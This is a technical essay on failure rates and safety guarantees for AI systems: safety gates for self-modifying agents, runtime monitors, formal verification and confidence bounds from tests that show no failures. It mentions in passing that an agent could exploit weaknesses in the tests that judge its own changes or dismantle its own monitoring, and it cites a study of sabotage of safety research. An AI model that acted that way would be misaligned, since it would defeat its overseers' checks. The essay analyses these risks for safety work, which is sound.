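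These are rates per period, so a growing number of users can cancel out a lower failure rate per use. If the rate per use halves every year while the number of uses doubles, the expected number of failures per year stays the same.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas give the general rule. Let pₙ be the chance of a failure in period n.

- If the sum of all the pₙ is finite, then with probability 1 there are only finitely many failures. The periods do not have to be independent.
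- If the sum is infinite and the periods are independent, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many failures.

The first lemma holds because the sum is the expected number of failures, and a count with a finite average cannot be infinite with positive probability. The second holds because 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, so the chance of no failure between periods m and N is at most e to the power −(pₘ + … + p_N). For any m, this tends to zero as N grows, so with probability 1 there is always another failure.

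A failure rate that tends to zero is therefore not enough to guarantee that failures eventually stop. The rates must also have a finite sum over all periods, as they do for 1/n² but not for 1/n. Even then, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma allows some failures. If periods are independent, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum is finite and no single period has a failure rate of 1. For such periods with rates of 1/n² from n = 2, the expected number of failures is about 0.64, and the chance of at least one is a half.

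### How fast the rate has to fall

If the failure rate has a floor above zero, independent trials will eventually produce a failure. For a system to have a lasting chance of never failing, its rate must fall towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per period for 10 periods, then 0.01 for 100 periods, 0.001 for 1,000 periods, and so on. The system has a 35% to 37% chance of getting through each stage without a failure. By the end of the sixth stage, the rate is one in a million, but the chance of having had no failures is only 0.23%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

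Improvement by any constant factor each period is enough to leave some chance of never failing. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that chance is about 29%. The improvement can also slow down over time. Rates of 1/n² have a finite sum, though they fall by only about 0.2% between periods 1,000 and 1,001, and by about 0.02% between periods 10,000 and 10,001. Rates of 1/n fall by about half those percentages, and eventual failure is certain. Rates of 1/(n ln² n) fall more slowly than 1/n² and still have a finite sum. There is no slowest schedule that works, because for every schedule with a finite sum, another falls more slowly and also has a finite sum.

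Designers of an agent that rewrites its own code might want it to make a billion successive changes with no significant chance of a critical failure. One proposal is to track a quality score X between 0 and 1 that reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe occurs, and then stays there. If X never falls on average from one step to the next, its expected value at any later time is at least its present value. Because X is at most 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is at least its expected value. An agent that starts with X = 0.99 would therefore have at least a 99% chance of never failing, even with some randomness at every step.

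This proposal arguably only restates the goal, a positive probability of never failing, because if that probability is positive, it can itself serve as X. With failure rates of 1/n², it starts at 1/2 and rises to N/(N + 1) once the agent has survived period N. With independent rates of 1/n, no suitable X above 0 exists. X may still be useful for thinking about trade-offs, such as accepting a risk now for information that reduces later risks, but somebody would have to show that X doesn't fall on average.

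### Gates for self-modifying systems

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let fₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n, the probability that it accepts a change that is unsafe. Let sₙ be the probability that it accepts a change that is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

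- the sum of the fₙ is finite, which bounds the risk, and
- the sum of the sₙ is infinite, so that the system does not stop improving.

As with the rates of 1/n², a finite sum gives independent steps only a positive probability of never letting an unsafe change through. Scrivens's claim that the first condition makes the system almost surely safe over infinitely many steps is therefore too strong.

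The main theorem concerns gates that judge a change by some of its features, when safe and unsafe changes can have the same features.

1. The gate accepts the changes whose features lie in some set A. So s is the probability of A among safe changes, and f is its probability among unsafe ones.
2. Let h be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common a given set of features is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Then s is the integral of h over A, weighted by the distribution of unsafe changes.
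3. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives s ≤ C f^β, where β = 1 − 1/α. Here α is any number above 1 for which the average of h^α among unsafe changes is finite, and C depends on that average.
4. If fₙ is at most c/nᵏ for some k above 1, then sₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(kβ). The sum of the sₙ is finite if kβ is above 1, which holds if α is above k/(k − 1).

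The steps are correct if such an α exists. Under these risk schedules, a gate with bounded risk accepts only finitely many improvements on average. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart. The best gate with a false acceptance rate of 1% accepts about 9% of safe changes. If the false acceptance rate must be one in a million, the best gate accepts about one safe change in 11,500.

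Scrivens notes an exception for risk that shrinks very slowly, such as fₙ = 1/(n ln² n). These rates have a finite sum, but their powers f^β do not, so step 4 fails. The two conditions are compatible here, at least for the normal distributions above, because the best gate's sₙ is roughly proportional to e^√(2 ln n)/(n ln² n). Its sum is infinite, since the exponential outgrows every power of ln n. A proposition in Scrivens's appendix that extends the impossibility to every schedule with a finite sum therefore cannot be right. Its proof relies on a bound that grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

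The exception helps little in practice. For the same normal distributions, Scrivens calculates the maximum number of safe changes that any such gate can be expected to accept if its false acceptance rates add up to 1. This maximum is about 9 over 100 steps, 33 over 10,000 steps and 87 over a million steps.

### A gate with no false acceptances

Scrivens contrasts these gates with a verifier whose false acceptance rate is exactly zero. Suppose a controller keeps a simulated robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance r moves the robot's path by at most Lr. The verifier accepts exactly the changes smaller than m/L, none of which can cause a collision in those scenarios. If L is correct, the verifier attains a rate of zero, but only for the listed scenarios.

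The theorem does not apply to the verifier, even though the verifier is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. The verifier reads all the parameters, and the region it accepts contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which breaks the theorem's assumption of overlap. A trained classifier that accepted only this region would also have a false acceptance rate of zero. A gate can reach that rate if it can pick out a region free of unsafe changes, and the verifier uses the proof about L to find one.

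The strength of the result depends on how one obtains L. For small controllers (up to 17,408 parameters), Scrivens uses analytical bounds and calls the zero unconditional. These bounds are very conservative. At the largest size, the bound on L is about 770 times the estimated value, so the verifier accepts only tiny changes.

For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Scrivens let 147,456 added parameters vary and estimated L by random probing, with a safety factor of five. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe. But a false acceptance rate of zero depends on the estimate of L, and the tests don't prove it, because a rate of 1% would still give 50 safe results in a row about 60% of the time.

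A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), gives an example of what can go wrong with estimates. To let a simulated robot arm improve beyond one accepted region, Scrivens checked the best controller found there and built a new region around it, ten times in a row. With obstacles in the workspace, four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks. In one of those four, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the controller's parameters almost stopped changing. So a gate can keep accepting changes, as the second condition requires, while the system hardly improves.

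The companion paper also tested 18 classifier gates on a controller with 240 parameters, and none met both conditions. One, a deep network, had classified all its training examples correctly, but its false acceptance rates in testing added up to at least 52. No finite test can show that a sum is infinite, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the rates would not have fallen later. Some of these classifiers read all the parameters, so their failure is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

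### Error budgets

A developer can also fix the total risk first and divide it among the updates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that adopt a change only after a statistical test shows an improvement. The nth test may wrongly accept a useless or harmful change with probability at most b/(n(n + 1)), where b is the total risk allowed. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1), these limits add up to b over infinitely many tests. The chance of ever accepting such a change is therefore at most b, however the updates depend on each other, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before.

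Later tests have smaller allowances, so they require more evidence. With b = 0.05, the tenth test has an allowance of 0.00045. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with at most 512 observations detected a modest improvement 29% of the time with an allowance of 0.05, but 4.6% of the time with the allowance for the tenth test. They also prove that if the likelihood ratio of the evidence in each test is at most some constant C, the expected number of accepted changes is at most Cb. Scrivens's exception requires features that are arbitrarily strong evidence of safety, so it cannot occur when the ratio is bounded. But for 512 yes-or-no observations, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the bound does not predict when a real system would stop improving.

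*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a schedule that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/(n log²(n + 1)), and leaves the millionth test about 1,500 times as large a share of the budget as Wu and colleagues' schedule does. Sengupta says nobody has proved the whole design safe, because an agent that proposes its own changes may exploit weaknesses in the tests, and each accepted change alters the conditions under which the next one is judged. A developer who knows the number of updates in advance doesn't need an infinite schedule. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a finite run of updates to an agent's prompts, code and tools. The error allowances only have to add up to the run's total, and the guarantee doesn't require independence either.

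### Dependence, repair and finite use

Dependence between periods can change the chance of never failing without changing any period's failure rate. Suppose one random number U between 0 and 1 is drawn at the start, and the system fails in each period n, from period 2 onward, whenever U is below 1/n. The rate in period n is still 1/n, but the system never fails if U is at least 1/2, so its chance of never failing is one half instead of zero. Dependence can also make failure certain when the sum of the rates is finite. For example, if a system fails exactly once, in period 1 with probability 1/2, in period 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, the rates sum to 1 but the system is certain to fail. With or without dependence, the chance of ever failing is at most the sum of the rates, so a sum below 1 always leaves some chance of never failing.

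Software failures often come in clusters, for example when many users make the same unusual request on one day. If the running example's failures came in bursts of 100, the expected number in a billion uses would still be 460, but in about 4.6 bursts. The chance of at least one failure in the first million uses would fall from 37% to about 0.5%.

Repairing a system after it fails affects only the failures after the first. Suppose the running example's failure rate comes from 100 separate flaws of equal frequency, and the developer permanently removes each flaw the first time it causes a failure. The expected number of failures in a billion uses drops from 460 to 99, and the actual number can never exceed 100. The chance of at least one failure in the first million uses is still 37%. Real repairs may introduce new flaws, in which case there is no such maximum.

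Over a finite period of use, the sum of the failure rates during that period matters more than whether their sum over all time is finite. If the failure rate in period n is 10⁻⁹/n, the rates have an infinite sum, so independent failures would go on forever. But over the first million periods the rates add up to only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. This system is far safer over that time than one with rates of 1/n² starting at n = 2, which has about a 50% chance of failing at least once, even though its rates have a finite sum. Whether the sum is finite determines what happens in the limit, but the difference may take longer to appear than any system will exist.

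### Tolerable rates

If the number of uses is limited, people can state a failure rate they will accept. A rate of T/n is enough to keep the chance of any failure in n uses below T. For a 1% chance over a billion uses, this is one in 10¹¹, and the running example's rate is about 46,000 times too high.

For many harms, even that is stricter than necessary. Suppose each use of a system is worth a dollar and each failure costs $100,000. At the running example's rate, failures cost about 4.6 cents per use, so the system is worth using even though it will fail hundreds of times in a billion uses. People accept similar trade-offs when they fly or drive. Insisting on a rate of zero could cost more than the failures do, because the easiest way to reach zero is often to refuse requests or reject every update.

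This reasoning assumes that losses add up and that use continues after each one. An irreversible harm may break both assumptions. If the first failure ends all further use, a constant failure rate p means an average of about 1/p uses before the end, or 2.2 million in the running example, and the benefits of later use are lost. Repair does not help if the failure disables whatever was supposed to correct it, for instance if a system dismantles its own monitoring. Wu and colleagues point out that even restoring an earlier version of a system may not recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed.

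For harms like these, the total risk over the whole period of use is a better target than the rate per use, and it does not have to be zero. If people want the chance of an irreversible failure to stay below 1% forever, they can allow 0.5% in the first year and half as much in each following year. No year requires a failure rate of zero, but the limit quickly becomes very strict. In the tenth year the allowance is about one in 100,000, and if people use the system a billion times that year, it can fail in no more than about one in 10¹⁴ uses.

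## Formal proof and zero by construction

Confirming a failure rate of one in 10¹⁴ by testing would take hundreds of trillions of tests. A proof can show that a rate is exactly zero, because it covers every input in a stated range, while tests cover only a sample. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a small example. Researchers used an automatic method to convert a neural network that had learned to add into a Python program that implements the same algorithm. They then proved in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof is about the Python program, so it does not cover any input on which the network behaves differently.

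### Safe runs and their limits

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave an exact definition of a safety property. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to P. P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that every run with the same first i states as σ is also outside P.

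A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. "The valve never opens while the pressure is too high" is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as the valve opens under too much pressure.

It follows that a limit of safe runs is safe. A sequence of runs σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … has limit σ if, for every i, every run from some point in the sequence onwards has the same first i states as σ.

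1. Suppose every σₙ is in P but σ is not.
2. By the definition, there is an i such that every run with the same first i states as σ is outside P.
3. Because the runs converge, some σₙ has the same first i states as σ, so it is outside P. This contradicts step 1.

In the terms of the opening section, a safety property is a closed set. "The program eventually stops" is not a safety property. If the nth run counts to n and then stops, every run stops, but the limit of these runs counts forever. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement a liveness property, meaning that any beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Someone watching a program can therefore catch a breach of a safety property when it happens, but can never be sure that a running program will not stop. Adding a deadline, as in "stops within 1,000 steps", turns the requirement into a safety property.

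A sequence of unsafe runs, however, can have a safe limit. If the valve wrongly opens at step n of the nth run and at no other time, the limit is a run in which it never wrongly opens. A developer who makes the failure occur later in each version gets closer to that safe run, but every version still fails.

Proofs of safety properties usually rely on an invariant, a set of states that the program never leaves. The proof shows that the starting state is in the set, that every possible step from a state in the set stays in the set, and that no state in the set is bad. These three facts about states and single steps are enough to guarantee that no run, even an endless one, reaches a bad state.

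### Masking forbidden outputs

A model that samples from a full softmax gives every output a positive probability. A mask removes some outputs before the system samples:

1. The model computes a score for each possible next token.
2. A separate program finds the tokens that are forbidden at this point and replaces their scores with minus infinity.
3. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so forbidden tokens get a probability of exactly zero. The others keep their relative probabilities and now add up to 1.
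4. The system draws a token.

Suppose a model has written "how to build a", each of the words below is a single token, and the mask forbids "bomb".

| Next word | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| bomb | 0.90 | 0 |
| grenade | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| bicycle | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The probability of "bomb" is now zero, and further use or training cannot raise it while the mask is in place. But the chance of a dangerous continuation has only fallen from 99% to 90%, because most of the probability moved to a word that the mask does not block. The mask guarantees only that the model never writes this token, while the developer probably wanted it never to explain how to make a weapon, a requirement that no list of tokens can express.

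Banning even one word takes some care. If the vocabulary also contains the pieces "bo" and "mb", the model can spell "bomb" in two steps, so the mask has to depend on the text so far and forbid "mb" after "bo". It must also permit at least one token at every step, or the system has nothing to draw.

Masking one token at a time can also change the relative probabilities of harmless outputs. Suppose a model writes three letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the mask forbids b straight after a. Of the 27 possible texts, 21 do not contain "ab". Dymetman's restricted distribution, which keeps their relative probabilities, would give each a probability of 1/21. The masked model writes "aaa" with probability 1/12 and "ccc" with probability 1/27. Both methods give every text containing "ab" a probability of exactly zero.

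### Blocking actions at run time

For a system that acts in the world, whether an action is safe usually depends on the situation. A runtime check therefore needs a set of situations from which safety can always be maintained. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall in metres, the safe set is every combination of d and v with d ≥ v²/10. This excludes some situations in which the car has not yet crashed, such as travelling at 20 metres per second with 30 metres to go, because the car can no longer stop in time.

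The check works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an action for the next second.
2. The check calculates where the action would leave the car.
3. If the result is in the safe set, the car carries out the action.
4. If not, the car brakes instead.

Braking never takes the car out of the safe set. After t seconds of braking, the speed is v − 5t and the distance is d − vt + 2.5t², so the spare distance is still d − v²/10. The safe set is therefore an invariant, and a car that starts in it never hits the wall.

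Say the car starts 61 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the controller always proposes to hold that speed. The check allows this for one second, which leaves 41 metres, one more than the car needs to stop. The check blocks the next proposal, which would leave 21 metres, so the car brakes and stops one metre from the wall.

The proof does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a neural network of any size, even one that is badly trained or steers toward a crash. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the same arrangement of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a target for certification. The hard part is usually finding a safe set and a backup action that works everywhere in it. Braking is a good backup for a car on an empty road, but an aircraft needs a different one because it can't stop in flight.

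### Bounding a network's outputs

To prove something about the network itself, developers can use neural network verification, which checks whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Most tools do this by propagating bounds on the inputs through the network, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network outputs the sum of the two, which is required to never exceed 1.5.

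1. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement.
2. Split the region at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is always 0, so the output is at most 1.
3. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron is always 0, so the output is again at most 1.

These three short calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. The bound in step 1 was loose because it allowed both neurons to be positive at once, which is impossible. Verifiers use tighter bounds and split regions more cleverly, but many follow the same pattern, called branch and bound.

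Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams entered in 2025, and there were 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. The networks in 2026 had from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Among the properties were:

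- robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change its label,
- monotonicity, such as a larger input always giving a larger output,
- limits on the output for a given range of inputs, for example in predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part,
- the stability of a simulated drone under a neural controller, and
- limits on how far a network's plans for a power grid can violate physical constraints.

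The largest network, an image classifier, had only 18 verification problems, some of which changed a single pixel. The two image classifiers in the transformer set had about 70,000 parameters each, while large language models have billions. They had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

Robustness proofs also cover only small regions. In the transformer problems, each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture could change by up to 1/255, one step up or down in an ordinary image file. That region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different pictures, far more than anyone could test, but only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all pictures of that size. A proof for the neighbourhood of one photograph therefore implies almost nothing about the failure rate on new photographs. Proofs can cover much more of the input space for networks with few inputs, such as the competition's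 aircraft collision networks, which have five.

Some of the tools offer less than a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs by sampling and searching, so its developer calls its "no violation" verdicts high-confidence but unsound. Two others include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### How hard verification is

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on the difficulty of verification. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Each neuron is either on or off, and once we fix which are on, the network is a linear function that is easy to check. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations.

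Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that verifying even simple properties of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their result concerns an idealised transformer in which each attention head picks out a single position in the text, whereas ordinary transformers blend information from many positions.

For Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation if they have enough memory, whether the system will ever write a forbidden word is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. For any program Q, one can build a system that runs Q and then writes the forbidden word if Q stops. A verifier that could always tell whether a system ever writes the word could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A real computer has finite memory,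 so a program could in principle find the answer, but there are far too many memory states to check.

These results are about the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and developers can choose what they build. For example, a program always stops if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times, and showing this does not require solving Turing's problem. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, argued in the comments on a critical post that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems to be verifiable. The car's runtime check is an example, since its proof does not involve the network. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, as the competition's organisers report for one of the small transformers, whose training included a penalty based on its output bounds.

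Finding a proof can be much harder than checking it, so an untrusted system can do the search. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. An AI system could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would only have to trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked.

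### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

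"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed. That bound may be zero, but only "relative to the world model".

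In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the post on which Omohundro commented, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only certain bugs in the code. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

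Biology is even harder to model. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk hosted by FAR.AI, also describes such proofs as far beyond current biology.

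One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more feasible because it works like a mask, comparing each order with a list and refusing any match. It has the same weakness, since a dangerous sequence not on the list would get through.

Another commenter, Agustin Martinez Suñe, objected to Dickson's claim that advocates of the approach expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. He wrote that the approach calls for a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure, and that the specification can allow some probability of harm. That is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition includes probabilistic bounds and even guarantees that hold only in the limit.

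But it does not answer the objection about modelling. Dickson considers a DNA machine that produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than one that never does. Many useful guarantees lie between those two, such as a bound of one in a billion. But proving a bound that low requires a world model that is almost never wrong about anything that matters, which is nearly as hard to get as a model good enough to prove zero. Omohundro argues that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Other commenters doubted that anyone could connect those laws to complex systems without experiments at every level.

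Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. The model can include a wide range of things a person might do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. The car's check could treat uncertain brakes this way, by assuming the weakest braking that could occur. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also shrinks the safe set, so the check blocks more actions.

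The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director explained that AI had progressed so fast that general verification tools were now a better investment than specialised AI systems. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. As of May 2026, the programme's applications started with cybersecurity, which has the best precedents. In an earlier US programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks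 by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

This change brings the programme closer to what its critics accept. Dickson thinks verified code is worthwhile, and expected AI to help find proofs but not to help much with modelling and specification. Ammann likewise writes that as proof search improves, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

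### Conditions on a proved zero

A system with a correct proof of zero failures can still fail in use, because the specification may leave out the harm that occurs, as the mask on "bomb" left out grenades. A commenter on Dickson's post gave a harder case. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is unclear how anyone could specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover every system the program might affect.

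The world model may also be wrong. If ice reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second every second, the same runtime check lets it hit the wall at about 8.5 metres per second. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system with a constant failure rate of ε has the same chance of n safe uses, so a proof of zero failures in the model then guarantees no more than that failure rate would.

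The checker must also be correct. A few hundred lines of code are easy to inspect, but neural network verifiers are large programs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Two researchers using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built the 2026 runner-up in two months. If a verifier gives only a verdict, without a proof that a simpler program can check, confidence in the verdict depends largely on how well people have tested the verifier. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers, so when a result is very close to the limit, the running network may not match the proof.

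Small software details can matter just as much. Suppose the earlier sampler, with 2²⁴ possible random numbers, the lowest of them 0, picks the first token whose running total of probabilities is at least the number drawn. If the first token in the list is masked, its running total is 0, so the sampler still picks it whenever it draws exactly 0. This happens about once in 17 million draws, although the token's calculated probability is zero.

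Finally, the hardware has to behave as the proof assumes. Cosmic rays can prevent this, and so can attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose chips and sensors that come with proofs, including a guarantee that tampering will be detected. Dickson replies that a buyer would still have to establish that the machine they have is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

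## What a test with no failures shows

An evaluator who cannot inspect a system can still test its answers. The running example fails about 4.6 times in ten million uses. If the evaluator asks it 10,000 independently chosen questions, there is about a 99.5% chance that every answer will be acceptable and the measured failure rate will be zero.

### Measured rates start at zero

Training may bring a system's true failure rate ever closer to zero without reaching it. But the measured rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, so it starts at zero for any system that passes its first test.

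If the evaluator keeps testing the running example, the first failure comes after 2.2 million tests on average. If it comes at exactly that point, the measured rate jumps from zero to about 4.5 in ten million. It can never return to zero, because later successes do not cancel a failure. As the tests continue, the measured rate converges to the true rate with probability 1, so the sequence starts at zero but has a limit above zero. A fault-free system's measured rate stays at zero, but the two systems have identical records until the first failure.

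### The rule of three

A test without failures still rules out high failure rates, at a stated level of confidence. For 95% confidence, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. This probability falls as p rises. It is exactly 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The evaluator rejects those rates and keeps the rest.

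The value in step 2 is the 95% upper confidence bound. Since 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), which is close to 1 − 2.996/n for large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Chance that the running example passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 2.991 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.95% |
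| 10,000 | 2.995 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.996 in a million | 3 in a million | 63% |

To bring the bound down to the running example's rate, an evaluator needs about 6.5 million tests without a failure. The running example itself has a 5% chance of passing that many tests, and on average it would fail three of them. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower, or 1.6 in 100 million. A developer who wants to demonstrate a certain rate through tests without a failure therefore has to build a system whose actual rate is much lower.

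The 95% means that evaluators who calculate bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate is. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below its bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. Higher confidence requires more tests to reach the same bound, since the bound is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. At 100% the bound is 1, because any system that sometimes succeeds could pass a finite test by luck.

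The bound approaches zero as n grows, but it is above zero for every n because 0.05^(1/n) is always below 1. This is also how the first developer's failure rates of 1/n behave in the opening table. The bound depends only on the number of clean tests, so it stays above zero even if the system is fault-free.

### Published results with no failures

If Scrivens's 50 safe changes to GPT-2 were independent draws, the 95% bound on the verifier's false acceptance rate is 5.8%.

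Many reports of zero failures cannot be converted into a bound this way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage, but its summary doesn't give the number of trials. With 30 independent trials the bound would be about 10%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%.

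The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" against its cybersecurity safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A count of attempts would help less here than in a test with randomly drawn prompts, because people who look for jailbreaks learn from each attempt. The rule of three does not apply to such a search for the same reason, although a long unsuccessful search does make an easy jailbreak less likely.

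### An interval of zero width

A common way to calculate error bars treats the measured rate r as if it followed a bell curve around the true rate. The 95% interval is then

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

If r is zero, the square root is also zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. Ten clean tests and ten million produce the same interval, which excludes every positive failure rate. The formula also fails just above zero, giving a negative lower end for one, two or three failures in 100 tests.

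Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this method for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) They show intervals that shrink to a single point on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They also simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

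The bootstrap, another popular method, fails for a similar reason. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the recorded results, and a record of 10,000 successes contains no failures to draw.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. They consider the exact interval, known as Clopper–Pearson, somewhat too wide. After 100 tests with no failures, the upper limits are 3.70% (Wilson), 3.59% (Bayesian) and 3.62% (exact), so the choice matters little here, and none of the intervals collapses to zero. These limits are above the 2.95% in the table because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

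When failures are rare, it takes far more than "a few hundred" tests before the bell curve can be trusted. The main simulations drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so hardly any involved a system that fails once in a million uses. With 10,000 tests of the running example, the interval is the single point 0 about 99.5% of the time, so a method that should contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it only about 0.5% of the time.

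### A billion hours

In aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is therefore reasonable, but it exempted software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought software should have to meet quantitative targets too, and asked whether anyone could show that it did.

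Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it. Under one standard way of representing complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀/(t + t₀).

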